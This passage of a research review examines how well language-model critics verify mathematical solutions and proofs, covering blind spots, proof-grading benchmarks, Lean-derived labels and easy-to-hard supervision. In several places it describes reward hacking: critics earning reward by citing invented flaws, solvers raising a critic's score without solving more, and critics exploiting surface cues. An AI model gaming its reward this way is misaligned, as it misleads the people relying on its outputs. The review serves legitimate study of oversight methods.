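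GPT-4.1-mini also checked 98,782 wrong solutions for self-contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. These surface errors became less common as generators got stronger. This fits the suggestion in OpenAI's original GSM8K paper that a critic may rely on coarse heuristics. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models miss localized errors in nearly correct solutions and accept correct work more reliably than they reject incorrect work.

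Wrong reference answers could exaggerate the trend. If a benchmark's answer to a problem is wrong, a strong generator may give the true answer, and a critic that accepts it appears to have missed an error. But this can't plausibly explain the whole fall. For that, three quarters of the solutions marked wrong would have to be right, assuming Qwen2.5-72B still caught 68% of Qwen3-32B's real errors and accepted all the mislabeled solutions.

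The difference matters a great deal for filtering. Suppose half of a generator's solutions are right and the critic accepts 90% of those. If it rejects 68% of the wrong ones, 74% of the solutions it accepts are right. If it rejects only 17% of the wrong ones, 52% are right, compared with 50% without a critic.

### When a better critic helps

On average across all the math problems, models that were better at solving were also better at judging, but the relationship depended on difficulty. The table uses balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, so guessing scores 50%. All figures are approximate.

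| Average solve rate of the problems | Critics compared | Their own solve rates | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% (hard) | Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B | 40% and 60% | 70% for both |
| 40–50% (medium) | A weaker model and Qwen3-32B | 50% and 80% | 70% and 75% |
| 90–100% (easy) | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B | Near 100% for both | 10 points apart |

On medium problems, critics' judging improved almost linearly with their own solving ability. On hard problems, judging improved at first and then leveled off. Zhou and colleagues think this is because even the best solvers in the study were not good enough at those problems. On easy problems, every strong model can find the answer, so critics differ mainly in whether they notice subtle errors in another model's solution. A critic's own score on GSM8K is therefore a poor guide to how well it will judge GSM8K solutions.

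To see when a better critic is worth paying for, the researchers kept only the solutions that a critic accepted and measured how many were right. GPT-4o had little or no advantage over Qwen2.5-7B in three situations:

- On very easy problems, both critics recognized nearly all the correct solutions.
- On very hard problems, neither could judge reliably.
- With strong generators, both missed most of the errors.

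This is a weak argument for small critics, because filtering with either model raised accuracy by about 10 points at most in all three cases. Balanced accuracy can also make a small critic seem more reliable than it is. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models were only about 10% behind frontier ones on that measure when checking proofs, but up to 25% less consistent with themselves.

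Critics helped weak and mid-strength generators most. On 181 fairly easy problems, Gemma-2-9B trailed Gemma-2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering with GPT-4o and by 2.5 points afterwards. This was one of the larger reductions. Across all the math problems, filtering usually closed 30–50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two critics that reason at length, the "thinking" versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. These still accepted fewer of the correct solutions to harder problems. Unlike the other critics, they also rejected more of the wrong solutions as problems got easier, but this could be because weak generators produced a larger share of the wrong solutions to easy problems. They too rejected fewer of the wrong solutions from stronger generators, though their rejection rates apparently fell to middling levels rather than very low ones.

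So longer reasoning helps but doesn't remove the problem. However, none of the generators reasoned at length, and all of them are far behind the best models of late 2026. The strongest critics have also improved, as gpt-oss-120b's results on ProcessBench's older solutions showed. The critic's strength relative to the generator is probably what matters, so Zhou and colleagues' percentages shouldn't be read as fixed rates for any particular class of model.

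### Judging one's own family

Lu and colleagues found that critics help least with their own solutions. This makes a strong generator, or another model from the same developer, a poor critic of the generator's work, even though it is often the most natural choice. Among the critics they tested, better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

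Part of this may again be because stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch. When a model judges its own work, a stronger critic is also a stronger generator. The same is roughly true when it judges other models in its family, since the Qwen3 models are all fairly strong and the Llama 3 models are weaker. Only the comparison across families keeps the generators much the same while the critic improves.

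Lu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of shared habits by measuring how similar models are. They turned each model's solutions into vectors that represent their meaning, then compared the vectors for each pair of models. Critics accepted more wrong solutions from generators that resembled them, even when the critic and generator came from different families. But two strong models will also resemble each other because both often write the same correct solution, so similarity partly measures strength.

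Training a model to reason had a similar effect. It raised the Qwen3 models' solving accuracy by 35.4 points on average and made them more useful as critics of other model families but less useful as critics of themselves. These results are averages over nine tasks that range from Sudoku to social science, so the size of the effect in mathematics is uncertain.

Using a different model doesn't guarantee different blind spots. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) summarizes a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues that covered over 350 models, largely on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models made more similar errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an estimate that nine frontier judges together provide only about two independent votes.

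*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows why shared blind spots limit repeated checking. It gives each wrong solution its own probability $\alpha$ of being accepted. If a solution must pass $k$ checks, the share of wrong solutions that get through is the average of $\alpha^k$. Consider two critics that each accept 40% of wrong solutions:

- The first accepts every wrong solution with probability 0.4. Five checks let through about 1% ($0.4^5$).
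- The second always accepts 30% of them and accepts the rest with probability 1/7. Five checks still let through 30%.

The paper argues that developers should test a critic on its generator's own errors, since a critic can do very well on random or planted errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. The paper's claim that stronger generators worsen this problem comes from Zhou and colleagues, so the paper isn't separate evidence for that claim.

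Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by one model (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). A strong reviewer from another developer did not find significantly more of them than the original model did in a fresh session. However, one review from each caught 56.7% of the errors between them, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. This suggests that mixing critics can help, but errors planted in software are weak evidence about the mistakes a model makes naturally in mathematics.

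### Would outcome-trained critics miss the same errors?

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this question with trained critics. They sorted generators into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. For each problem, they paired a right and a wrong solution from the same generator, using known answers as labels. The critic scored only if it picked the right solution with the pair in both orders.

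All nine critics trained on weak generators' solutions did worse on strong generators' solutions to the same problems. The critics came from training three base models on GPT-4o's critiques with three methods, which were imitation of critiques with correct verdicts, direct preference optimization (DPO), and a combination of the two. DPO trains the critic to favor a critique with the correct verdict over one with the wrong verdict.

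One solution in every pair in this test is wrong, so a habit of accepting everything can't alone explain the drop. Retraining on strong generators' solutions helped every critic, by up to 7.6 points with DPO but only slightly with imitation.

In the reverse test, eight of the nine critics trained on strong generators' solutions did worse on weak generators' solutions, though these drops were generally smaller than those from weak to strong. If strong generators' errors were only harder to spot, these critics should have done better on the weak solutions. Suppose an unfamiliar generator lowers a critic's accuracy by $f$ points and a strong generator lowers it by $h$ points. Moving from weak to strong solutions then lowers accuracy by $f + h$, and moving from strong to weak lowers it by $f - h$. Both drops are positive and the first is larger, so $f > h > 0$. By this rough reasoning, strong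 generators' errors are harder for trained critics to spot, but unfamiliarity matters more.

That is fairly encouraging, because developers can use new training data to fix unfamiliarity. But the experiment used no reinforcement learning, and its training problems were already at olympiad level.

Zhou and colleagues' pattern would fully apply to a critic trained on easy outcome labels only if, among other conditions, the critic remained lenient after training, which is doubtful. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a prompted critic accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model, accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong solutions in the second test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easy to spot, but training can make a critic stricter. A stricter critic would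 catch more of a strong generator's errors because it would reject more solutions overall.

The critic would also have to keep relying on surface errors or on its own answer. Training on outcome labels does little to discourage either, since both can produce the right verdict. Training on labeled errors might discourage them more. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with such labels improved the rejection of invalid proofs on two of three test sets.

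Finally, the generators would have to be stronger than those the critic trained on. A critic trained on easy problems almost inevitably learns from weaker generators, because strong ones make few mistakes on those problems. DeepCritic and RefCritic both gave some help to generators larger than themselves, but those tests measured the final accuracy of the answers, which doesn't show how many errors the critics missed.

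Training the critic on the current generator's solutions to harder problems would supply the missing errors, but those problems would need labels. *$V_1$* warns that when the two learn together and the critic trains on pairs of solutions that are both wrong, the generator can start writing empty or trivially wrong solutions, which the critic earns high rewards for rejecting. Hard problems mostly produce pairs in which both solutions are wrong.

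## Does the skill carry over to proofs with no final answer?

Critics trained on problems with final answers can find some errors in proofs, but the evidence is limited. Heimdall, which learned from outcome labels alone, judged 9 of 10 olympiad proofs correctly, but rejecting all ten would have been right for 8. A small critic trained on human-marked MATH solutions beat guessing by 7 points on one set of olympiad proofs and by 13 on another. Critics trained on proofs do better, though in one test the leading models of mid-2026 still accepted a quarter or more of the flawed proofs.

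### No answer to match

A proof problem states the conclusion to be proved, so almost every attempt ends with the right statement, and a developer can't tell sound proofs from flawed ones by comparing last lines. Critics also can't check a proof by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. A critic can still look for its own proof, but two sound proofs of the same theorem may have almost nothing in common.

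A step can also fail without any miscalculation, and a critic that only redoes calculations would miss the error. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, print an attempt at a problem from the 2024 IMO. The attempt shows that a certain set can't contain both $d$ and $-d$, then assumes that all the set's nonzero members have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set $\{1, -2\}$ contains no such pair but has members of both signs. Even if the stronger claim were true of the set in the problem, the proof would need an argument for it.

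How much justification a proof needs is partly a matter of convention. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, while olympiad graders usually require more justification. So a critic's verdict on a proof can differ from the graders' even when its assessment of the mathematics is correct.

### Hard2Verify

For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues took 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the IMO and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions, and the researchers kept 200 of them. Annotators, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps and found 780 of them wrong. They rejected any step that contained a mistake, built on an earlier mistake, or relied on a result that the solution hadn't properly stated and justified. Only 37 of the 200 solutions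 are entirely correct, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

About a fifth of the solutions are to problems with a definite answer, so the benchmark isn't purely a test of proofs.

| Critic | First-error F1 | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 94% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.6 | 95% | 62% |
| o3 | 57.3 | 95% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 88% | 79% |
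| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4 | 90% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.3 | 97% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.3 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 98% | 10% |

The last two columns follow from the averages that Pandit and colleagues publish. If $m$ is the plain mean of the two rates and $h$ their harmonic mean, the rates are $m \pm \sqrt{m(m-h)}$.

Weak critics fail by accepting almost every step, right or wrong. All the critics in the table accept about the same share of correct steps, but the share of wrong steps they catch falls from 79% at the top to 10% at the bottom. Llama-3.3-70B ranks last, though it averaged a respectable 58.0 on ProcessBench.

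Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3. By the same arithmetic, it rejected 78% of the flawed solutions, but it correctly identified the first wrong step in only 28% of them. It also accepted only 56% of the sound solutions. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM had the opposite problem from Llama's. It flagged roughly half or more of the correct steps, and its F1 was 8.4.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they agreed at one point. (The polynomials $x$ and $x^2$ agree at 1.) Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model from ByteDance, accepted the step without mentioning the gap. It also accepted a proof by cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 had left out a case. DeepCritic made a similar mistake with its pattern of remainders.

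These results don't show how much of the fall comes from the lack of a final answer, because the problems are also harder than those in ProcessBench, the generators are much stronger and the marking is stricter. More reasoning improved gpt-oss-120b's judgments of steps, raising its harmonic mean from 61.5 at low reasoning effort to 74.6 at high effort. Taking a majority vote over several low-effort critiques barely improved the results of the smaller gpt-oss-20b, perhaps because each critique checked the same steps too quickly.

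### Is checking a proof easier than writing one?

The three generators also judged their own solutions. On all but a few problems, each judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests a critic may not need to be as strong as the generator.

This is an easy standard to meet, though. A model that approves every step it writes will agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right, so the share it judges correctly equals the share it writes correctly. To do better, it only has to flag more wrong steps than correct ones. The result shows that the models check their own work better than they would by approving everything, but it doesn't show that checking is easier than writing.

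Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, compared how well 11 models wrote and judged proofs on 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Models that wrote better proofs also tended to be better at rejecting invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78). But proof-writing correlated only weakly with the overall score for judging (0.21), partly because some models that were good at writing proofs also rejected many valid ones.

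### Heimdall's ten proofs

*Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) comes closest to testing this, because its training used no proofs and no labels on individual steps. Shi and Jin took contest problems with known answers, had R1-Distill-Qwen-32B write 16 solutions to each, and trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning on its verdicts on those solutions.

The training set excluded every problem on which the sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. Otherwise the critic could earn rewards by judging how hard the problem looked, accepting solutions to easy problems and rejecting solutions to hard ones. Training without this filter gave worse results. With it, the critic's accuracy in judging whether solutions to AIME 2024 problems were correct rose from 62.5% to 94.5%.

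To test Heimdall on proofs, Shi and Jin chose 10 non-geometry problems from 2024 and 2025 national olympiads. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote one proof for each. They changed Heimdall's prompt to have it check whether every step was correct instead of whether the final answer was, and had experts assess both the proofs and Heimdall's critiques. Heimdall accepted the two sound proofs and found the errors in seven of the eight flawed ones.

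One of the seven was about a hockey team choosing a captain. The $n$ players stand in a circle, and each starts by voting for the person on the left. In each round, every player in turn switches to whomever their current choice is voting for. The task is to prove that all the players agree after $n$ rounds. The proof assumed that each vote jumps a fixed number of places around the circle, which is wrong because the votes change during the round. Heimdall rejected the proof for this step while noting that the conclusion was true, so an outcome label would not have caught the error.

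Catching seven of eight flawed proofs is a good result, but the trial is tiny. The 95% confidence interval for the share Heimdall would catch runs from 47% to nearly 100%. Shi and Jin didn't test the base model on the same proofs, so it is unknown how much critic training helped. The proofs also came from the generator that had supplied Heimdall's training solutions. That generator solves only two problems in ten, so its mistakes may be fairly obvious. Heimdall missed a subtler error, an assumption that the proof used without stating it.

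Heimdall's result is some evidence that outcome labels can train a critic to judge proofs. But Heimdall was trained on competition problems, so its result provides no evidence about labels from easy problems.

### From MATH solutions to olympiad proofs

*LeanPRM* includes a larger test of transfer from easier material. The researchers trained two critics from Qwen3-4B, each with 500 reinforcement learning updates on a different dataset. One dataset was PRM800K, which has human marks on solutions to MATH problems. The other was a new set of proofs with steps labeled by Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs mechanically. They tested both critics on ProcessBench, on Hard2Verify and on IMO-GradingBench, which has about 33 human-graded proofs for each of 30 problems.

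| Critic | ProcessBench (first-error F1) | Hard2Verify (balanced accuracy) | IMO-GradingBench (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no critic training | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean-labeled proofs | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

Part of the PRM800K critic's 26-point gain on Hard2Verify probably comes from learning to finish in the right format, as with ThinkPRM, rather than from transfer. The untrained model scored well below the 50% that guessing would get, and the scoring counts an unreadable answer as wrong. On IMO-GradingBench, where the untrained model started above 50%, the critic gained only 3 points.

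The PRM800K critic was also nearly useless for choosing proofs. It accepted about 79% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench, though human graders had passed only 30%. When it chose among 16 proofs, it was right 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The proof-trained critic did only slightly better, at 35.9%.

Transfer was also weak in the other direction. Training on proofs raised the ProcessBench score by less than a point, even though most ProcessBench problems are easier than the proofs. If difficulty were the only obstacle, training on harder material should have helped more. The two tasks seem to require different standards of marking, and each critic learned the standard of its own training set.

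*LeanPRM* didn't train a critic on the same proofs with labels from another source, so it can't separate the effect of its labels from the effect of simply training on proofs.

### Critics trained on graded proofs

An alternative is to train on proofs graded by experts. Shao, Luo and colleagues did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025). They collected 17,503 contest problems, mostly olympiad-style, and had a DeepSeek model write and revise proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound overall but with minor errors or gaps, and 0 if fundamentally flawed.

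The critic lists the problems it finds and then scores the proof. If the expert's score is $s$ and the critic's is $s'$, the critic's reward was at first $1 - |s' - s|$. Shao and colleagues soon saw that a critic can earn full reward under this rule by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it objects to flaws that don't exist, much as RL Tango's critic did.

Their remedy was to grade the critiques too. Experts scored how accurate and well justified a sample of critiques was, and a second model learned to predict those scores. Leaving aside a formatting term, the critic's reward became

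$$R = \left(1 - |s' - s|\right) \times R_{\text{critique}}$$

so that a correct score supported by an invented flaw earned little. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. The second model did this grading itself, however, and the critic had trained to please it.

Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and this let Shao and colleagues stop using human graders:

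1. The critic writes many separate critiques of a new proof.
2. If a critique reports a flaw, the model checks several times whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported flaw survives, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or into the bin.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure produced all the new labels, and spot checks showed that they agreed well with expert judgments. The final system wrote proofs and revised them using its own critiques. Experts gave it full marks on five of the six IMO 2025 problems and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam. The fully solved contest problems had passed all 64 of the system's checks, so the critic was reliable at least on the proofs that mattered most to the final score.

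### Better mathematics or stricter marking?

A critic can agree with graders more often just by becoming stricter. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, suspect that this is mostly what their critic learned. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B by reinforcement learning on about 3,000 human-graded proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, rewarding correct verdicts, and tested it on 204 proofs from recent competitions.

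With its usual prompt, the untrained model accepted nearly every proof, and only 23% of those it accepted were valid. Training raised that share to 54%, but a stricter prompt raised it to 58% without training. A separate test used hard problems with known answers, and half of the solutions had the right answer. Among the solutions the model accepted, 60% had the right answer before training and 63% after, a difference within the noise. Training also reduced the share of right-answer solutions that the model accepted from 67% to 17%. Some of the right-answer solutions it rejected may have had flawed reasoning, but probably not most of them.

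Mahdavi and colleagues also found that critics can use shortcuts to judge graded proofs. On the test set of the Open Proof Corpus, they tried a rule that doesn't check the mathematics. It labels a proof "incorrect" if the text contains the word "triangle". Otherwise, it labels the proof "correct" if the text contains a row of three dashes and "incorrect" if it doesn't. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It works because models write many invalid geometry proofs, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the valid proofs, often separate sections with dashes. A critic trained on such data could learn to look for dashes instead of checking the proof.

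More varied training data is one defense. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 20,904 proofs from several problem sources, using four generators and several methods. One method was to mask key steps of a reference proof and have a model fill them in. Three models judged each proof a total of five times, and the researchers kept a proof only if all five judgments agreed. People checked samples from each combination of source, method and generator, and threw out 12 of the 30 combinations they audited.

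This took under 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 for marking everything. After training on verdicts alone, an 8-billion-parameter critic improved from 71.6% to 76.8% on the project's own test set, from 70.8% to 75.7% on the Open Proof Corpus, and from 59.3% to 67.5% on a third set, ProofBench. Gains of similar size on outside benchmarks make it less likely that the critic learned only the habits of its own data. (They don't rule out stricter marking.)

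Kong and colleagues measured how each change to their critic affected its score on 94 held-out proofs, where the score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on valid and invalid proofs. A 35-billion-parameter model scored 61.5 before training, 66.4 after training with a reward for the verdict, and 69.0 when the reward also covered the reasoning behind the verdict. Adding more expert-marked proofs, most of them flawed, made the critic too harsh and lowered its score by 2.6 points. Adding valid proofs, which the researchers made by repairing flawed ones, produced the largest improvement and raised the score to 79.1. The score rose to 82.1 when a proof was accepted only if it passed eight separate checks.

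GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same proofs. But the trained critic's lead may shrink on unfamiliar theorems, because it was trained on other proofs of the benchmark's problems.

### How good are the best proof graders?

The full AdvancedMathBench test for critics has 888 model-written proofs for problems from university courses, textbooks and doctoral exams. Experts judged each proof and located its first fatal error, if it had one, ignoring slips that a small correction would fix. Kong and colleagues scored each critic's verdicts alone, then again with credit only when the explanation also matched the experts'.

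| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections rested on the wrong objection, so its verdicts alone overstate how well it finds errors. It also rejected many valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a real error. The invalid proofs it accepted mostly contained faulty reasoning or incomplete arguments, which a critic may notice only by considering the proof as a whole.

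In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) separated finding a possible error from confirming it. One prompt searches the whole proof, then smaller and smaller pieces, for anything suspicious. A second checks whether a single objection is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. They set the threshold so that the system rejected no more than 5% of valid proofs, because valid proofs of hard problems are too rare to discard.

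| Method, using gpt-oss-120b | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | Research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 16 verdicts | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| Search, then confirm | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| Same, after training the confirming model | 90% | 83% | 62% |

The figures are percentages of invalid proofs rejected. The research problems come from First Proof, a project that collects questions from working mathematicians, and none appeared in the training data. Training added 19 points on Putnam problems but only 4 on research problems, which is still positive transfer. Each set has at most 50 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows one or two false rejections, and a single proof can move the threshold a lot.

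Moshkov, Ge and colleagues entered a system in the 2026 IMO, where its proofs were officially graded (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026). The system was built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which were trained to judge proofs partly on 236,360 critiques by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its own critics had estimated a total of about 32, as did a separate jury of models after the contest.

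Both panels gave too much credit to the same two proofs, which Moshkov and colleagues describe as a shared blind spot. The error was only about two points out of the 14 available on those problems, so the critics evidently recognized that neither proof was close to complete. They did better than the benchmark scores would suggest, though on only six problems.

Human graders still agree with each other more than models agree with them. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA olympiad and had two experts grade 48 of them from 0 to 7. The experts' agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and none of the 20 models matched it. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the source of IMO-GradingBench, also used human experts for its main results, even though its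 automatic grader had a reference solution.

### Labels from machine-checked proofs

Proof assistants can supply labels on hard problems without any critic. Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so the label is as reliable for an olympiad theorem as for a school exercise, and nobody needs to know an answer in advance. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's check of each step to reward the model that writes the proof. But Lean can't confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and it can't check a prose proof until someone translates it into formal language. In May 2026, Barkallah and colleagues noted that formal libraries were far from covering modern research.

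*LeanPRM* uses Lean to label the steps of written proofs as right or wrong. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes each step both as an ordinary sentence and in Lean. It gets no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stay in the proof. Every step before the first one that fails in Lean is labeled right, and that step and all later ones are labeled wrong. A second model call then tries to separate mathematical errors from slips in the formal code. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps, without human marking.

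The "correct" labels are much more reliable than the "incorrect" ones. When Claude Opus 5 audited a sample without seeing the labels, it disputed 1 of 52 proofs labeled correct but found nothing wrong with 20 of 47 labeled incorrect. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that came mostly from formalization. Even so, in each of the two largest remaining categories, the auditor judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be mathematically sound, although Lean had rejected the code.

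Barkallah and colleagues borrow the structure of formal proofs without the formal language. A model rewrites the proof as short blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and checks each block separately. In a test on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, the method found considerably more of the errors than a critic that read each paper whole. It still relies on a language model to judge every block.

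## Can a critic trained on easy labels supervise a solver on harder problems?

A critic trained on easy labels can help pick the right answer from many attempts at a harder problem, but there is little evidence that training a solver on the critic's scores makes it better at such problems. In the original experiment, a solver trained only on easy problems with known answers solved 37 of 262 hard test problems. A solver that also trained on hard problems, with a critic's scores as the reward, solved 39. Later experiments show that a solver can learn to raise a critic's score without solving more problems.

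### Hiding the answers to levels 4 and 5

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, split the MATH dataset by difficulty level. They used the solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5, to imitate problems that nobody can mark yet. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than writing one, so a critic's skill should carry over to hard problems better than a solver's.

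The solvers and critics started from Llemma, an open math model with 7 or 34 billion parameters. One version of the experiment used PRM800K, which has human labels for each step. The other used MetaMath, a set of solutions written by ChatGPT, with step labels from Math-Shepherd's rollouts. The MetaMath critic therefore learned from final answers alone. Its data also included GSM8K.

### Choosing among answers

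Sun and colleagues first used the critics to weight a vote. If solution $i$ gives the answer $a_i$ and the critic's score for it is $s_i$, the chosen answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the product of the scores for the individual steps.

In one level-5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer and, at the same speed, 90 seconds to travel the length of a hallway. The task is to find the hallway's length in meters. The most common answer, with 139 votes, was 36, which comes from mixing hours and seconds in one equation. The right answer, 10, had 99 votes. The critic's scores added up to 11.3 for the solutions that gave 36 and 23.7 for those that gave 10, so the weighted vote selected 10.

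Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on levels 4 and 5 than on the easy levels. With weighted voting over 1,024 samples per problem, the 34-billion-parameter solver reached 52.5% on the whole test set. Majority voting over 256 samples reached at most 46.0% after the same easy-only training. A 7-billion-parameter critic also improved the 34-billion-parameter solver's accuracy. The critics helped most in algebra and precalculus and least in counting and probability, perhaps because errors there more often come from setting up the count incorrectly than from miscalculating.

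On PRM800K, a critic trained on outcome labels supervised the solver nearly as well as one trained on human step marks, though the step-trained critic was slightly ahead on hard problems. A critic trained on both did best. The outcome-trained critic was worse than the step-trained one at judging individual steps on a balanced test (64.3% correct, compared with 80.4%) but better at judging whole solutions (71.7%, compared with 63.5%).

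Sun and colleagues also found that the outcome-trained critic agreed more with the step-trained critic than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. They take this as a sign that it had learned to check the reasoning. The two critics may also agree because they were built on the same model and make the same mistakes, but the 64.3% shows that training on outcome labels produced some skill at judging steps.

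Their coding experiment used only outcome labels. They trained critics on introductory problems from APPS, a set of programming problems, then had the critics choose among 16 programs for each harder problem. The test had 100 introductory, 300 interview and 100 competition problems. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement over a random choice the critic achieved.

| Solver and critic | Problems | Random choice | Critic's choice | At least one of 16 right | Share of possible gain |
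|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | Introductory | 11.0% | 19.0% | 39.0% | 29% |
| | Interview | 1.6% | 5.0% | 9.3% | 44% |
| | Competition | 0.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 50% |
| Code Llama 34B | Introductory | 19.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% | 44% |
| | Interview | 5.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% | 42% |
| | Competition | 2.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 17% |

The critics achieved about the same share of the possible gain, or more, on the harder interview problems as on the introductory problems they trained on. This is good evidence that critics trained on outcome labels for easy problems can help with harder ones, though in programming rather than mathematics. The competition results are very weak evidence because they rest on one to three problems.

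### Two more hard problems

Sun and colleagues then used the critic as a reward to train 7-billion-parameter solvers, mainly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples new solutions from the solver throughout training. The reward came only from the critic on hard problems but also included a check against the known answer on easy ones. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of problems solved, out of 238 easy and 262 hard problems.

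| Training of the solver | PRM800K, easy | PRM800K, hard | MetaMath, easy | MetaMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 67 | 32 | 105 | 39 |
| PPO on easy problems, known answers | 100 | 37 | 121 | 40 |
| PPO on all problems, known answers for all | 100 | 28 | 121 | 35 |
| PPO on all problems, easy answers and critic | 108 | 39 | 128 | 42 |

The PRM800K solver's accuracy on hard problems was 12.2% before reinforcement learning, 14.1% after training on easy answers, and 14.9% when the critic also scored hard problems. In both versions of the experiment, that last step raised the number of problems solved by two. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 39 out of 262 runs from about 11% to 20%, so the result is compatible with no gain.

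Most of the benefit of adding the critic came on easy problems, where the solvers gained eight and seven. Adding the critic both exposed the solver to the hard questions and gave it step scores on the easy ones. Without a PPO run that used the critic only on easy problems, we can't tell which change helped.

The abstract's headline is that a solver reached 34.0% on the full test with human supervision only on easy problems, ahead of the previous best of 33.0% for a solver trained on all levels. That lead is five problems out of 500. Another MetaMath solver, trained by repeated rounds of DPO, also reached 34.0% and solved the same number of hard problems, 42, without training on any. When hard problems scored by the critic joined its training data, it solved only 28. (The reason is unclear. The paper's rule for building training pairs requires a score difference above 1, which the critic's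 score alone, between 0 and 1, could never produce.)

The evidence supports only part of the headline claim, that labels on hard problems weren't needed in this setup. Giving PPO the true answers to every problem produced no more correct solutions to hard problems than giving it answers to only the easy ones, and possibly fewer. But if true answers to hard problems didn't help these solvers, the experiment was a poor test of whether a critic could replace those answers.

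Known answers to hard problems may also have influenced training through the validation set. Sun and colleagues used accuracy on that set, which covered all five difficulty levels, to decide when to stop training. A developer without answers to hard problems couldn't choose a stopping point this way.

### Most accepted solutions can be wrong

A critic's usefulness as a filter depends heavily on how often the solver succeeds. Suppose the critic accepts 70% of correct solutions and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If the solver succeeds at a rate $s$, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

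$$\frac{0.7s}{0.7s + 0.2(1-s)}$$

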